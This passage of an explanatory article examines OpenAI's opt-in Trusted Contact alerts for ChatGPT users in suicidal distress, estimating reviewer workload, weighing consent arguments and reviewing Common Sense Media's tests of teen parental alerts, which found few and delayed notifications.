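OpenAI says that a "small team of specially trained people" reviews these cases and that it tries to finish each review in under an hour. A small team could not review cases from 1.35 million people a week, or about 8,000 an hour. If each review took ten minutes, more than 1,300 reviewers would have to be working at all times, and OpenAI would need over 5,600 full-time staff to cover the week.

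If 1% of those people had an active contact, reviewers would receive about 80 cases an hour. At ten minutes each, those cases would keep 13 or 14 reviewers busy around the clock, which would take about 56 full-time staff. That is a fairly large team, but a large company could staff it.

The software would also send reviewers some false alarms. If 1% of the 900 million users had a Trusted Contact and the software wrongly flagged 0.05% of them each week, reviewers would get about 4,500 more cases a week, or 27 an hour.

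These are averages, and a one-hour target is hardest to meet at the busiest times. Suppose OpenAI had enough staff to review 80 cases an hour, and 160 an hour arrived for three hours one evening. By the end of those three hours, 240 cases would be waiting, and the last person in the queue would wait three hours. Keeping every review under an hour would require a lot of spare capacity, or a way to put the most urgent cases first.

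Holly Wilcox, the suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that she would like companies to work with crisis services such as 988, and perhaps to have a trained person join the chat. This could help people who have nobody to name as a contact, but the workload would again be a problem. If each person needed 20 minutes, 8,000 people an hour would require almost 2,700 counsellors on duty at all times, who between them spoke all the languages ChatGPT's users speak. A trial could start with the cases that worry reviewers most.

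### How many people have signed up

OpenAI told NPR in August 2026 that it had seen "good adoption" of Trusted Contact, but did not say how many people had signed up or how often they used it. The company does not appear to have published any numbers since.

Without a number, "good adoption" could mean almost anything. Nine million sign-ups would be a lot for a three-month-old feature, but only 1% of 900 million users. OpenAI does release counts of some other interventions. It made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 and plans to begin publishing reports in early 2027, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). Rijo notes that the company gave no baseline for judging that figure, but even a count of alerts without a baseline would be more informative than "good adoption".

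NPR's September report gives some reason to doubt that many people have signed up for Trusted Contact. The reporter, Rhitu Chatterjee, used ChatGPT but had never seen a notice about the feature, and neither had her editor or several other users they asked. A colleague, Megan Lim, then opened a new account, and the sign-up process didn't mention it. When Lim asked ChatGPT about the feature by voice, it suggested she might be thinking of another app and didn't confirm that the feature existed until Chatterjee corrected it.

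A few journalists are a small, informal sample, but what new users see when they sign up affects many people. Most won't search the settings for a feature they have never heard of.

OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up a contact when a user seems to be having suicidal thoughts and significant distress. That suggestion reaches people who need a contact, but only once they are already in distress. If the woman with the lease invited her sister at midnight, no alert could go out until her sister accepted, which might be the next morning or six days later. Wilcox told NPR that, ideally, all users would be offered the feature before an emergency. A prompt during sign-up would be an easy way to do that.

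### Arguments for and against leaving the choice to users

Wilcox called Trusted Contact a small step in the right direction. She raised two objections besides the second-account problem, in which a user avoids an alert by switching accounts. If the chosen person doesn't accept, that could add to the stress in the user's relationships and worsen the user's mental health. The feature also leaves the user responsible for finding it, choosing someone and asking them, possibly while depressed.

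Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden and that others would be better off without them. Someone who has never told anyone may therefore be reluctant to name a contact. She doubted that a chatbot could help a person overcome this or replace a trained professional in working out who the contact should be. This is probably the most serious weakness of an opt-in system, because the people who most need someone to know may be the least likely to sign up. Rottenberg, who died before the feature existed, had not confided in any of the people she could have named.

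People in crisis could therefore be less likely than the average user to sign up. They could also be more likely to, since people who have been suicidal before have a reason to prepare, and ChatGPT may suggest the feature to people in distress. Either way, OpenAI's overall sign-up rate would not show how many of the 1.35 million have a contact.

There is still a good case for consent. Users who choose the contact can leave out a violent partner or a parent who would panic. They may also find it easier to stay honest with ChatGPT if they know in advance who might be alerted and that this person won't see the chat. Some people turn to AI because they are afraid to tell a professional, and some of them would probably stop telling ChatGPT too if it could contact their families without asking. False alarms would also do more harm without consent, because they could reveal private thoughts to someone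 the user never chose.

OpenAI's other main argument is that social connection protects people against suicide. In the launch post, Arthur Evans, head of the American Psychological Association, said identifying a trusted person in advance can make it easier to seek support, while preserving the user's choice. His association helped OpenAI develop the feature, so he is not an independent judge of it. But the experts NPR interviewed also stressed human connection.

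Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who reviewed Rottenberg's conversations, offers more direct evidence. Earlier in 2026, she and her colleagues held focus groups with people who have had suicidal thoughts and now sometimes use chatbots. Participants wanted a way to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly, for times when the thoughts became overwhelming. Whiteside tried the setup and found it quite simple, though she thought it might be harder for someone very upset. But the people in her focus groups were already in peer support groups, so they had told others about their suicidal thoughts. Their enthusiasm doesn't show that Trusted Contact would appeal to people who have told no one.

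The message to the user may also help even if reviewers send no alert. It encourages the person to contact someone they have already chosen and suggests what to say. The survey by Varadarajan and colleagues linked suggestions of this kind with more people reaching out, but could not show that they were the cause.

### Evidence from alerts to parents

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of how reliably Trusted Contact sends alerts. The closest evidence concerns a similar system for teenagers, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025.

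OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* describes a process in which software looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small trained team reviews the case, and OpenAI contacts the parents if there are signs of "acute distress". Once the parent's and teenager's accounts are linked, the alerts are on unless the parent opts out. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* now gives the threshold as "serious self-harm concerns". Parents may also get an alert if OpenAI bans the teenager's account over conversations about violence. In August 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens* announced additional alerts about eating disorders.

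Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns for children's safety online, tested these alerts through its Youth AI Safety Institute, which published the results in October in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Testers created more than a dozen accounts for invented teenagers, linked each to a parent's account and held explicit conversations about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert.

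The institute also ran two longer tests, each on an account registered to a 13-year-old and linked to a parent.

| | Before the August launch of ChatGPT for Teens | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that psychiatrists thought warranted a crisis resource | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts to the parent | 2 | 2 |
| When they arrived | 3 hours and 3 days after the first serious disclosure | Within an hour of testing on the topic |

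The headline on Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) makes the system look worse than these numbers justify. One alert can cover a whole conversation, and a parent would not want 251 messages about one child. The psychiatrists judged whether ChatGPT should have mentioned a crisis resource, which has a lower threshold than contacting a parent. The three-day delay is a much clearer failure. The alerts also didn't include when the conversation took place, so a parent could not tell whether the danger was from that evening or earlier in the week.

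An OpenAI spokesperson disputed the test with the new accounts, saying the researchers "didn't wait long enough" after linking them, according to NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026). The company told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. It updated a help page with this only after the tests. It told Tech Times UK that the delay applies only to linking, and that it has committed to sending alerts in under an hour after that.

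The objection is fair for accounts linked for less than three hours. But the institute found that some accounts had been linked for longer and still produced no alert. It did not publish how many, so readers can't calculate a failure rate.

The Youth AI Safety Institute concluded in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how serious a single conversation is, because they came only from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. That is possible, but four alerts from two accounts are too few to establish it. Those accounts also sent hundreds of prompts, so they had many more chances to trigger an alert. The institute discloses in the report that it takes money from industry, including makers of some products it tests, and says it keeps full editorial control.

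On the day OpenAI announced the teen version, the Youth AI Safety Institute warned in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them. Trusted Contact requires even more of people, since an adult has to choose someone and that person has to agree.

The parental tests show that signing up may not be enough, because an alert can arrive days late or not at all. They don't give an error rate for Trusted Contact, which has different users and may use different software settings. Trusted Contact would be easier to test because ChatGPT tells the user when it flags a conversation. If no alert came, researchers could see whether the software had missed the case or the reviewers had decided against an alert. But each invented crisis that reached the reviewers would take up time they might need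 for a real one, so it would be better to arrange such a test with OpenAI.
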